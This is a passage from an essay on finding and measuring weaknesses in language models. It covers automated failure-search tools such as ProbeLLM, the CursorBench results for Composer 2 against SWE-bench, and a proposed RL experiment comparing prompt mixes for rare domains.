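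*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divided its search for weaknesses between new topics and variations on questions that the tested model had already failed. The model writing the questions could search the web and run programs to check its answers. This method found 19 groups of related failures in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 from existing benchmarks, and 11 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2. Each question cost less than 10 cents.

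For the five models that Huang and colleagues report, between 32% and 51% of the failures didn't fit into any group. Two earlier tools left more ungrouped, at 61% and 77%. Huang and colleagues also compared generations of GPT and Mistral models and found that failures became concentrated in a smaller number of specialised areas, such as hyperfine splitting, a detail of atomic physics. If this continues, broad tests will become less useful for finding the remaining weaknesses.

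Searching for failures can cost much less than testing at random. In a study of assistants that answer questions about meetings, *Evaluation-as-Search* found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random testing did. According to *FailureScope* (2026), about 50 tasks chosen from an existing list of categories are enough for a reasonable profile of a new model's weaknesses. But if there are 100 domains, 50 tasks would leave at least half of them untested.

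Developers also can't use searches to estimate how often a model fails, because searches select for failures. Suppose two checkpoints are each right half the time and make unrelated mistakes. If a developer collects questions that the later checkpoint got wrong, the earlier one will score about 50% on them and the later one 0%. RL will seem to have made the model much worse, though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Developers can use searches to decide which subjects to test, but they need to write new questions to measure the change.

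### What a test drawn from real use can miss

Cursor tests its coding models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions, which can reveal weaknesses that public tests miss. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median instructions are 390 characters long, compared with at least 1,185, so the model has to work out more of what the user wants. Because the sessions are private, models are also less likely to have seen the answers in training.

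CursorBench also separates models more clearly. In Cursor's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but 28 points higher on CursorBench.

Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, improved much more on this test than on the public one:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, tested by Cursor | 65.1% | 73.7% |
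| SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi's published score | 73.0% | 73.7% |

We would expect this if training on common uses mostly improved those uses. But Composer 2 had also had extra pretraining on code, and it had been trained with Cursor's own tools, which Kimi hadn't. Cursor reports that scores on CursorBench rose steadily during RL, so RL seems to explain some of the gain.

CursorBench is likely to miss weaknesses in work that Cursor's engineers rarely do. A bank's 40-year-old payroll program would appear in it only if somebody at Cursor had worked on something similar. Cursor regularly updates the test to match how developers use its product, but this doesn't fix the problem. Cursor's RL tasks also reflect common uses, so the training and the test could easily leave out the same things.

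I think Cursor is right to use a test like this, since it measures what most of its customers need. But it should also use a second test, which could have a fixed number of tasks for each of several dozen unusual languages, databases and types of software, however few customers use them. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest this would be informative, because coding agents with similar scores on a mainstream test differed enormously on esoteric languages.

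### An experiment that would test the claim

To test whether prompt popularity caused a change, a developer would need to run RL twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts that match user traffic and once with prompts spread evenly across domains.

With 50,000 prompts and the 100 domains from the worked example, the two sets would look like this:

| | Matched to traffic | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
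| Prompts in each popular domain | 4,000 | 500 |
| Prompts in each rare domain | about 111 | 500 |

Everything else should be the same, including the amount of computing, the training method and the KL penalty. Hu and colleagues' experiment is a good template because its three copies of one small model differed only in the subject of their training problems. Zhou and colleagues came closer to the question here by training on uneven mixes of four domains, but none of those domains was truly rare.

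Two differences between the sets could spoil the result. If rare prompts have less reliable reference answers, poor scoring might make the evenly spread run do badly. And if the model always fails the rare prompts, it will learn very little from them. The developer should use expert-checked answers in both sets and choose prompts with a similar range of starting pass rates. The developer should also repeat each run at least three times with different random seeds, since two runs with identical settings can produce different models.

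I would also leave another 20 rare domains out of both sets. This would show whether a more even mix helps only with the subjects it includes or with neglected subjects in general. If rare domains start at 50%, the main possibilities are:

| Rare domains after traffic-matched RL | Rare domains after evenly spread RL | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 55% | Training mostly on popular topics harms rare ones |
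| 50% | 55% | Popular prompts do no harm, but rare topics miss out on practice |
| 48% | 48% | RL harms rare topics with either mix |
| 55% | 55% | Rare topics benefit equally from either mix, so any remaining gap has another cause |

The 20 extra domains matter most in the first two cases. If the model also does better on them after the evenly spread run, variety itself helps, and a developer could improve a model on thousands of rare subjects by training it on a few hundred. If it doesn't, the model needs practice on each subject, and no developer could write enough prompts to cover them all.

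Academic researchers could run a small version with an open model such as Olmo 3. A large developer could use its own models and real traffic, but it would also have to decide what counts as a better result. Suppose the traffic-matched run scores 90% on popular domains and 48% on rare ones, and the evenly spread run scores 86% and 55%. Weighted by traffic, the traffic-matched run scores higher, at 81.6% compared with 79.8%. A developer that relied on that score would release the traffic-matched model, even though the other model was 7 points better on the rare domains, which make up 90 of the 100.
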